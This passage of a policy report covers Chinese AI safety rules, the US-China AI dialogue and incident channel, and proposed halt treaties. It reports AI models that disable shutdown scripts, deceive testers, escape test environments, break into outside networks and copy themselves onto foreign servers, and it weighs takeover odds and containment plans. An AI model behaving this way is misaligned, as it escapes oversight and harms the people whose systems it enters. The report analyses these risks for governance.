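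The authorities enforce these rules. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the internet regulator can take down services that have not made the required filing, app stores have to check compliance, and prosecutors have charged the founder of a service called Alien Chat over AI-generated pornography. China therefore has a working system for keeping AI products off the market, while the United States has only an informal one.

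However, the measures apply only to services offered to the public. A company can train a model and use it for its own research without filing anything. In 2026, American models broke out at this stage, during their developers' own tests. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap.

### Rules about control

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is the first Chinese statute with provisions on AI safety. It commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring. But *AI Safety in China #23*, by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, concludes that the law creates no new binding duties for developers.

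Guidelines that the internet regulator and other agencies issued for AI agents in May 2026 come closer to addressing misalignment. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the right to make the final decision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Hiring outside assessors is optional for developers, and China has not proposed placing monitors inside companies.

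Chinese courts may also put some pressure on careless developers. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion from the Supreme People's Court under which AI software providers are liable for harm only if they were at fault. According to the official commentary, developers owe more care when a system is more autonomous. The American SAFE AI Act would impose a stricter liability rule.

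| Measure | Date | Binding on developers | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Yes, for public services | Not covered |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | No new duties | General wording on risk monitoring |
| Guidelines on agents | May 2026 | Guidance | Named as a risk |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | No | Covered in detail |
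| Comprehensive AI law | Not yet passed | It would be | Unknown |

On 3 November 2026 China's planning agency promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, Caixin reported, but the agency gave no date. Scholars have published drafts of their own, including one from Zhejiang University.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's most detailed official discussion of losing control of AI is in a framework written by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, under the internet regulator's guidance. The first version, in September 2024, did not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. Version 2.0, in September 2025, added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. In a commentary on the regulator's website, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called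 the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" (China Daily, 2025).

No part of version 2.0 is enforceable, but *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats it as a possible preview of later standards and rules.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released in September, describes misalignment much more concretely. It covers models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive testers or hide what they can do. It cites industry reports of models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, and of others that broke into real outside systems to improve a test score. The preface says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether people can still predict and control its development.

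The same framework makes innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety. Officials can cite it to support faster growth as well as to hold back a dangerous model.

The framework could still become binding in part. The content tests began as a technical document from TC260, and regulators then used them to judge filings. In May 2026 a TC260 working group discussed 16 proposed national standards on AI safety, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes plans for eight more on agents, six of them within one to two years. These are mostly about data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but they also cover limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. If regulators added a test of this kind to the filing process,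 every company offering a service to the public would have to pass it.

### What safety bodies and companies do

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, is China's counterpart to the UK AI Security Institute. It is a network of existing universities and institutes, and it has no power to stop a developer from releasing a model. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that its main role was to represent China in international discussions. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who has warned of "existential risks" from AI.

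Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI published a framework for frontier AI risks in July 2025. It covers both misuse and loss of control. It sets red lines that no model should cross and lower yellow lines at which developers should strengthen safeguards. The laboratory tested recent Chinese and American models and found that none had crossed a red line. The framework is voluntary, so its red lines would restrain only companies that had agreed to them.

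Only 3 of the 13 companies in Anthropic's count for 2025 published safety test results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank, runs safety evaluations, but registration is voluntary, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

Chinese research on AI safety is growing faster than disclosure. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, EconoTimes reported in *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The models' safeguards against misuse improved in early 2026, but their safety against loss of control stagnated, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, so Chinese developers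 face the same problem as American ones.

To limit misuse, one Chinese company has reduced a model's hacking ability and another has delayed a release. In October 2026 Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking skill, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

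Moonshot gave up a selling point, since customers also use hacking skill to find flaws in their own software. But the new model was still far better at hacking than the previous Kimi model, which had scored 33% on the same test. Moonshot published the weights in November, so anyone with enough chips can train the missing skill back in. Removing this material does not make a model more likely to follow its instructions. Neither company had to slow its work on stronger models.

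### What the government wants

The Communist Party wants control at home, and *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that officials fear chatbots could destabilise society. This explains why the binding rules are about content. Officials who fear unrest do not necessarily worry about misalignment. Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS notes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, that the Chinese word for "controllable" can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A model could pass every political test and still behave like Mythos 5 on a long task.

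The government also wants growth. It aims for more than 90% use of AI agents and new smart devices by 2030, according to the legal publisher Chambers. This target gives officials a reason to make agents reliable, because companies won't hand work to a system that exceeds its instructions. It also makes officials reluctant to delay products over a danger that may be years away.

China's position as the follower also affects its choices. At a Politburo session in April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for "independent and controllable" AI hardware and software in the face of export controls (MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*). Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that Beijing sees AI as a decade-long contest over whose technology developing countries use and whose industries profit most from it. If so, a delay of a few months hurts China much less than it would hurt a country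 trying to reach superintelligence first. Schaefer thinks this helps explain why Beijing has been willing to slow some releases.

Finally, Chinese officials distrust American motives. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Amodei proposed slowing frontier development in September 2026, the foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". The state security minister had warned the same month that Mythos, a model made by Amodei's company, could endanger China's critical infrastructure. A government that regards a company's product as a weapon is hard to persuade that the company wants safety for everyone.

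Some engineers feel the same way. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his work within a year. Liu writes that he would gain nothing by slowing down, because other companies would build the same models anyway, and that he particularly doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

### China's proposals abroad

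China has asked for international AI rules since at least 2023, when it published its Global AI Governance Initiative. In July 2025 it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan included detailed safety proposals, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference found it unclear how anyone would carry them out. China also proposed a world AI cooperation body at the conference, and a year later it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

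Xi opened the 2026 conference himself. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. According to Arcesati, this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically from AI. But Fortune (2026) reported that he also objected to "overstretching" national security and to any single nation dominating AI. Open source and sharing came first among his four main points.

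These proposals are aimed mainly at developing countries. Many can't afford the best American models and would welcome cheap Chinese ones, so a body that spreads Chinese AI and writes rules for it promotes Chinese exports as well as safety. Schaefer doubts that the new organisation will gain real influence unless a wider range of countries joins. In August, the White House was reportedly drafting plans to ask other countries to stay out of China's framework (Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026)). Two rival sets of rules would make it harder to agree on a shared limit on dangerous models.

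### Whether Beijing would accept limits

Some people think Chinese leaders would accept limits on AI because they fear losing control of anything powerful. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements that support this. In 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition in AI to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able to press a stop button. Xue Lan, a policy scholar who helps lead CnAISDA, told the newsletter Pekingnology that loss of control is the most concerning kind of AI risk. MIRI campaigns for an international halt and chose the statements to show that one is possible, but the people it quotes include some of China's most senior officials.

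Others think Beijing uses safety as a bargaining position while it catches up. A CAICT report gave loss of control of human-level AI medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, observers at the conference found that regulators still focused on content and that companies treated safety as compliance. The observers did not expect proposals about loss of control to get far. The China Media Project (2025) says Chinese scientists who share Western concerns work under a party that wants AI mainly as a source of national strength.

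Both views explain part of the record. Chinese officials take loss of control seriously enough to plan for it, but no published rule yet requires a company to delay a model because of it. The foreign ministry's rejection of Amodei's proposal doesn't settle the question, because a government that feared misaligned AI could still refuse a pause designed by American companies. The analyst Lian Jye Su similarly said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US firms, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

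Domestic decisions that require sacrifice would be better evidence than more speeches, which a government would make whether it feared misalignment or was bargaining. A misaligned Chinese model would probably harm China early, so leaders who feared one would have reason to require control tests whatever the United States did. Leaders who were bargaining would hold such rules back until they got something in return. The strongest evidence would be a national AI law that covers models a company uses only internally, especially if regulators then delayed a popular model because it had evaded its tests.

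Limits on releasing open models would be weaker evidence that Beijing is worried about alignment. In July 2026 it was reported to be considering such limits, but Arcesati notes that it could be worried about leaking Chinese know-how instead.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observes in the DigiChina collection that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged, and paid it more attention as the models approached the frontier. If that attention keeps growing after China catches up, fear is a better explanation for it than bargaining. The reverse is true if it fades. The United States can't wait that long to choose a policy, but it can offer terms that don't lock in the American lead and see whether China responds with specific limits and accepts inspectors in Chinese data centres.

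## The US-China dialogue and incident channel

When Trump and Xi met in 2026, they agreed to keep talking about AI's risks and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither publicly offered inspectors or limits on AI development. The channel is meant to limit the damage after an incident, not to make models behave better. Above all, it is meant to reduce the chance that one government mistakes the other country's runaway model for an attack. It could also give both governments the same evidence about misalignment, which they would need before agreeing to anything larger.

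### What they agreed in September

Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a communication channel for SI incidents (Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026)). *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports the same two outcomes and says the next round is scheduled for November. Both governments called it the next exchange because they had already held one. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism took place at trade talks just before the visit (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

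The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese foreign ministry still called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* points out. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the September talks, even Trump says "artificial intelligence". In its November account, Trump says "super intelligence" and Xi still says "artificial intelligence". The difference is mostly stylistic, but it could cause trouble if the two sides ever write rules for the channel, because a Chinese official might think an "SI incident" involves only the most advanced systems.

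Neither announcement defines "incident". Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would trigger a call or what each side would tell the other.

Before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in the trade talks, has given the most detail on how the channel might work. In a speech on 10 November, he described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed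 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention testing before release.

American officials also set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

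### The November meeting in Shenzhen

The two presidents met again for about an hour on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the dispute over AI chips unresolved. The Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules again three days before the meeting.

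The main AI result became public the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the promise, one that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and another that no "major military operation" should start without a person. The first would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order that sent out a hundred drones.

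The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. In it, Xi says only that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that by late November neither side had explained how the promise would work.

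An earlier promise had firmer backing. In November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting. That promise was easy to make because neither country was known to want a computer to make the decision, and it included no means of verification. Bessent's version covers far more weapons, but so far it rests on an American official's description of a private conversation.

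Even a firm promise to require human approval for military decisions would do little about misalignment like that seen in the 2026 break-ins, because those models did not control weapons. Such a rule helps if a misaligned model is advising or running part of an army, but only if the person whose approval is required has the time and information to refuse.

It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Two days before the summit, the governments had announced no separate date for it. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described it as scheduled for that month. The governments may count the Shenzhen meeting itself as that round, since Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. No definition, procedure or list of contacts from a November round is publicly known. According to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by the Chinese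 state media account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), Chinese negotiators said in September that time was short and that they would leave the specific problems for November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What an incident channel needs

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the Moscow-Washington hotline in June 1963 because their communication had been too slow during the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, the Americans had taken nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. The hotline carried typed messages so that nobody would misunderstand something said in a hurry, and operators tested it every hour.

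The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved its value in the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, American carriers in the Mediterranean sent aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders could have thought the United States was joining the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier where the aircraft were going and why. An AI channel would similarly let one government explain a frightening event before the other draws its own conclusion.

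The hotline alone did not tell anyone when to call. The superpowers added rules for that over the next 24 years.

| What a channel needs | How the United States and the Soviet Union provided it | What Washington and Beijing have made public |
|---|---|---|
| A shared definition of an incident | A 1971 agreement covered accidental, unauthorised or unexplained events that could involve a nuclear detonation | None |
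| A duty or habit of reporting | The 1971 agreement required immediate notice if such an event could lead to nuclear war | An American expectation of prompt warnings |
| Technical staff at both ends | Operators worked around the clock, and from 1987 the two countries set up permanent centres to exchange notices | Nothing on who would staff the channel |
| Protection against using reports for advantage | From 1972 the two navies discussed dangerous encounters at sea in private annual meetings | None |

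The two governments first have to define which misalignment incidents to report. If the definition covers every escape from a test environment, officials will receive many trivial alerts and stop reading them, but if it covers only events that have already caused great harm, the alerts will arrive too late. A workable rule could require each side to report any case in which a model acted without authorisation on a system in the other country, whatever the damage. Officials could apply that rule without agreeing on what misalignment is or measuring how capable the model was.

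Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state media account, gives a list of what the rules must settle that is close to the one in the table, and adds a deadline for reports and consequences for a government that fails to make them. The account also argues that nobody can learn how the risks develop without the record of cases that reports would create. It is encouraging that a state media account is asking for firmer rules than either government has announced, although this is not an official negotiating position.

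An incident channel also depends on both governments being willing to answer it. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and for hours the American embassy could not get Chinese officials to answer its calls. The two countries set up a defence telephone link in 2008. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, but China refused.

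These were choices rather than technical faults. A Chinese official who answers before the leadership has settled on a position risks saying the wrong thing. Some Chinese strategists also think that a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks near China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A memorandum can't ensure that officials will answer calls.

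An AI channel may avoid some of this if technical staff run it and routine notices don't need a political decision. A notice could list addresses to block, for example, and the recipient could act on it without taking a position on Taiwan.

### A hypothetical escape into a Chinese network

Suppose a model at an American company breaks out of a test environment, finds stolen passwords and uses them to enter the network of a Chinese hospital group. Something similar happened to an American ally in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records.

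The hospital may be the first to notice the break-in. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious incidents to the authorities within hours, so Chinese officials could know by Saturday morning. They would know only that someone using American servers had skillfully broken into a hospital. They would have good reason to suspect American spies, because the NSA has early access to new American models.

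The company may not know that anything has happened. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January intrusion. If the company does notice, its lawyers will worry about lawsuits and prosecution in two countries. It might report to California, but state law gives developers 15 days in most cases and generally requires them to report a loss of control only if someone has died or been hurt. The White House's testing framework may call for faster reports, but it is unpublished. An alert to Beijing could therefore fail before any American official has to decide whether to send it.

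If the company calls Washington on Saturday, officials then have to decide whether to tell China. A report would embarrass the United States, show China how capable the model is, and give critics of American AI companies an example to use against them. Staying silent would do no harm unless China worked out what happened, in which case the United States would look as if it had attacked a hospital and hidden it. If officials rate the harm from reporting at 2 and the harm from being caught at 10, reporting is the better choice only if they think the chance of being caught is above 20%. They would then mostly report incidents that China was likely to discover anyway.

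If both governments promise not to publicise prompt reports or punish the companies involved, the loss from reporting might fall to 1, and officials should then call whenever the chance of being caught is above 10%. American aviation has used this approach since the 1970s. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, and the regulator learns about dangers it would otherwise miss.

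If Washington does call Beijing about an intrusion by an AI model, Chinese officials will have to decide whether to believe it was an accident, since a spy agency could use the same excuse. Chinese engineers would want the model's logs to check this, but the logs might show how the model got in. A first message could give only the time, the affected addresses, a statement that nobody ordered the intrusion, and instructions for blocking it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, similarly suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details.

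The worst case is a model that has copied itself onto Chinese servers. The American company can't switch that copy off, so it needs Chinese help. But asking for help would reveal to a rival where to find a frontier model, and Chinese officials who found the copy themselves might prefer to study it quietly. Both governments would have the strongest reasons to stay silent when the danger was greatest. An agreement could require whoever finds such a copy to delete it, but the other side would struggle to confirm the deletion.

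The same problems arise in reverse if a Chinese model escapes, a danger that China's safety framework recognises. It is much less certain that a Chinese company would admit an escape to Beijing, or that Beijing would then admit it to Washington.

### Whether talking leads to anything more

Sceptics think talks let governments look responsible without slowing anything down. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together" (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). Abiri calls the channel a good first step, but notes that it works only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

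The record partly supports the sceptics. American and Chinese officials held a formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed under Biden. Symbolic statements are also easy to produce. On the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, they and Vladimir Putin signed a declaration that promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). Bessent praised the military promise, but in the same interview he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

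Supporters reply that larger agreements need officials who know each other and procedures that have worked before. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, saw the September summit's working-level contacts as an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' friendship. That matters because a pause would have to outlast Trump, who leaves office in January 2029. The Cold War partly supports their argument, since the superpowers signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months after the hotline agreement. But the missile crisis had frightened both governments into wanting both agreements, so the hotline may have contributed little to the treaty.

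The supporters have the better case for keeping the channel, because it demands little of either country and could prevent a dangerous mistake. Their case that it will grow into limits on AI is weaker. Neither country has to slow its developers or give up any of its lead to agree to make a phone call, so the agreement is little evidence that either would accept a measure that required this. Sending an incident report would be better evidence, because the sender has to give something up.

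The two governments could start with incidents that are already public. American officials could send China a technical notice about the Australian intrusion, and Chinese officials could send one about Kimi K3's behaviour in its British test. Neither notice would reveal a secret, and both sides would learn who answers, how long a reply takes and which terms they understand differently. If they can't exchange notices about past incidents, they are unlikely to do it in an emergency, such as a model getting into a hospital's systems.

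## Two proposed agreements to halt or pause: the MIRI treaty and Plan A

The incident channel leaves both countries free to build stronger AI as fast as they like, but two groups of American researchers have proposed agreements that would restrict development. MIRI, which campaigns for an international halt, published a draft treaty in November 2025, and the AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026. Both proposals begin with the United States and China and rely on controlling AI chips, which are hard to make and hard to hide in large numbers. MIRI's treaty would stop development until alignment is solved, which could take decades. Plan A would stop it for about a year and then let it continue slowly under shared rules.

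### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would limit AI training based on the number of computing operations it uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
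| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so nobody could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could keep using the models they already had. Arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

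The treaty would require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored building within 120 days. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week, but would need almost two years to perform 10²⁴. The treaty can therefore place few restrictions on owners of smaller clusters.

The treaty also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or make violations harder to detect, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think a limit on compute would fail without such restrictions, because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two thirds each year. After four years at that rate, training with 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. They estimate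 that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews and whistleblowers.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the treaty. Its decisions would have to be unanimous, and any member could veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff. Other countries could join the treaty, and some might join the council.

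Countries that stayed out of the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them. If they worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually act to disrupt the work. Scher and colleagues consider these measures necessary because a halt that covered only the United States and China would probably last a couple of years before another country caught up. Members would not have to prove what a violator intended, because the treaty presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

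The halt has no end date. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. Leaders could also wait for solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power. People may never agree that these problems are solved, so such conditions could extend the halt indefinitely.

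Scher and colleagues say that once a model can do a substantial part of AI research, governments must control how people use existing models as well as limit training. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI has reached that point or is close to it. A treaty signed now would therefore need to be more intrusive than the one MIRI proposed in 2025.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, presents Plan A as a year-by-year story. The group recommends the plan but doesn't expect events to go this way. It chose to write a story because it thinks most AI policies look less workable once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

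In the Plan A scenario, AI is the main issue in the 2028 American election. In 2029 the new president proposes a deal, and China accepts. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that an enforced tie would be an improvement for China, because it shares the American worries about AI and is also losing the race. Under the deal, chip owners declare the chips they have, and both countries stop training new models while inspectors check the declarations. People can still use existing models.

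Training resumes in 2030, but companies have to publish nearly all their research, including how they train each model. Customers' conversations stay private, and companies keep the weights secret because anyone who had them could remove a model's safeguards. The two countries set a shared ceiling on capability and raise it together. Other countries join, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

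In 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field, development stops again. For the next five years, huge numbers of these systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while systems from other companies watch them for misbehaviour. Work towards superintelligence resumes in 2040 because by then researchers have good reason to trust the systems. If they did not, the pause could continue.

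### Mutually assured compute destruction

Chips keep accumulating under Plan A. The scenario figures given in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) imply that the world's AI compute grows about two hundredfold between 2029 and 2034. If the deal then collapsed, both countries would race with far more compute than they had before it.

To prevent this, the proposal would make the end of the deal lead to the destruction of the data centres built under it. In the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese centres, and China destroys the chips so that the United States can't have them. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. Each country could instead hold a switch that disables the other's new chips. The proposal calls this mutually assured compute destruction,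 and it is meant to make breaking the deal pointless without killing anyone.

The threat to destroy most of the world's compute may be hard to believe by the time it matters. In the scenario, AI systems and robots do about 85% of all work, measured by economic value, by 2035, so carrying out the threat would wreck both economies. This gives both governments a strong reason to keep the deal, but also a reason to hesitate before acting if the other side cheats only a little.

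### The alternatives and their odds

The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with other plans the United States could try. The middle column below shows estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the authors, assuming the country tries each plan from early 2029. The last column shows the range of five authors' estimates, as Hamamoto reports them.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that it happens |
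|---|---|---|
| A: a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects and use the longer lead for safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow American companies by law, without sabotage | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company uses part of its lead for safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |
| S: stop improving frontier models for at least a few years | Not given | Not given separately |

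Plan A is the authors' favourite but among the least likely, and all five consider Plan D the most likely. Plan A can still be worth working for, because Lifland estimates that shifting ten percentage points of probability to it from Plan D would lower the overall chance of a takeover by almost five points.

These numbers are guesses, and Lifland says he is not confident in them. The authors' estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D range from 10% to 55%. Greenblatt (2025), a co-author, put the risk of a takeover at 7% for an earlier version of Plan A. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, project director Daniel Kokotajlo gave Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. Lawfare reports that he has since changed his estimate.

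MIRI's treaty is a version of Plan S. Plan A describes such a halt favorably and says it might even be better than Plan A's own proposal. A halt is simpler, so regulators have fewer chances to make a fatal mistake.

### Whether to stop research or publish it

Researchers would stop looking for better algorithms under MIRI's treaty. Under Plan A, they would continue this work and publish their findings, and an international body would decide which methods were too dangerous to use.

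Publishing training methods makes misalignment easier to find, because rival companies and outside researchers could see how a developer had trained its model and raise the alarm. It also gives companies less reason to race, since none gains much by discovering a method first. Plan A adds that algorithms are bound to leak anyway. It prefers progress to come from more compute, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't withdraw an algorithm that has leaked.

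However, a hidden project could use everything the others published. If someone found a way to train dangerous AI on ordinary computers, publishing it would make it impossible to control AI development by controlling chips. A ban on research would make such a discovery less likely, but officials would have to decide which research to ban. Some alignment research also makes models more capable, so a broad ban could slow the alignment work that the halt is supposed to allow.

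Publication is the better choice if governments can find nearly all the large clusters and progress depends mainly on compute. Stopping research is better if one clever idea could make small clusters dangerous. The field's history gives some support to both views. Progress has mostly needed more compute, but the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much compute as two years of ordinary improvements in algorithms.

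### Whether more capability is safe

Plan A calls for stronger AI on the grounds that people probably can't solve alignment alone. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers would probably need more than a decade, while vast numbers of trustworthy expert-level systems might do it in a few years. Under Plan A those systems don't have to be fully aligned at first. Guards, monitoring and slow network connections would keep them from escaping while they worked.

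Scher and colleagues answer that any AI strong enough to solve the problem may be too dangerous to build. They also point out that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a plan to stop just below that level may overshoot it.

The break-ins of 2026 support MIRI's position on containment, though Plan A's data centres would have much better security than the test environments that failed. AI systems did well as researchers in Chen and colleagues' experiment but poorly on the TASTE test of research judgement. Better models might acquire that judgement, and Plan A relies on them doing so.

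### How long a halt can hold

Alexander thinks the biggest danger of going too slowly is that the deal will collapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left. Plan A predicts that even a well-run Plan S could collapse within about a decade, and that AI would have done less alignment research by then than it would under Plan A.

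Their argument also counts against Plan A. Lifland estimates a 35–40% chance that a deal of this kind would collapse or stop working properly within five years. If that risk stayed constant, about 60% of such deals would fail within ten years, and Plan A needs its deal to last eleven. A 30-year halt would have a 5–8% chance of lasting. The risk might fall with time, as governments got used to the deal and AI helped them enforce it.

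The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a more encouraging precedent, because it has been in force since 1970 and almost every country belongs to it. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea left and built them too. The treaty survived these failures, but MIRI believes that a single unaligned superintelligence anywhere would be fatal.

### What to limit

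An agreement has to define a limit on AI development. Compute is only an indirect measure of danger, but it is the easiest thing to limit because a developer can calculate it before training starts and inspectors can check the figure against the number of chips.

A limit on tested capability, such as the shared ceiling in Plan A, more directly targets what people fear. Scher and colleagues would prefer one if they thought it could work. But developers can only test a model after at least some training, when the dangerous model may already exist. A developer close to the limit also has a reason to test its model badly.

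OpenAI suggested perplexity on 30 November 2026. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may surpass people, and raise the limit only when they can show that their safeguards are good enough, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Perplexity, their suggested measure, is a score for how well a model predicts text:

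perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

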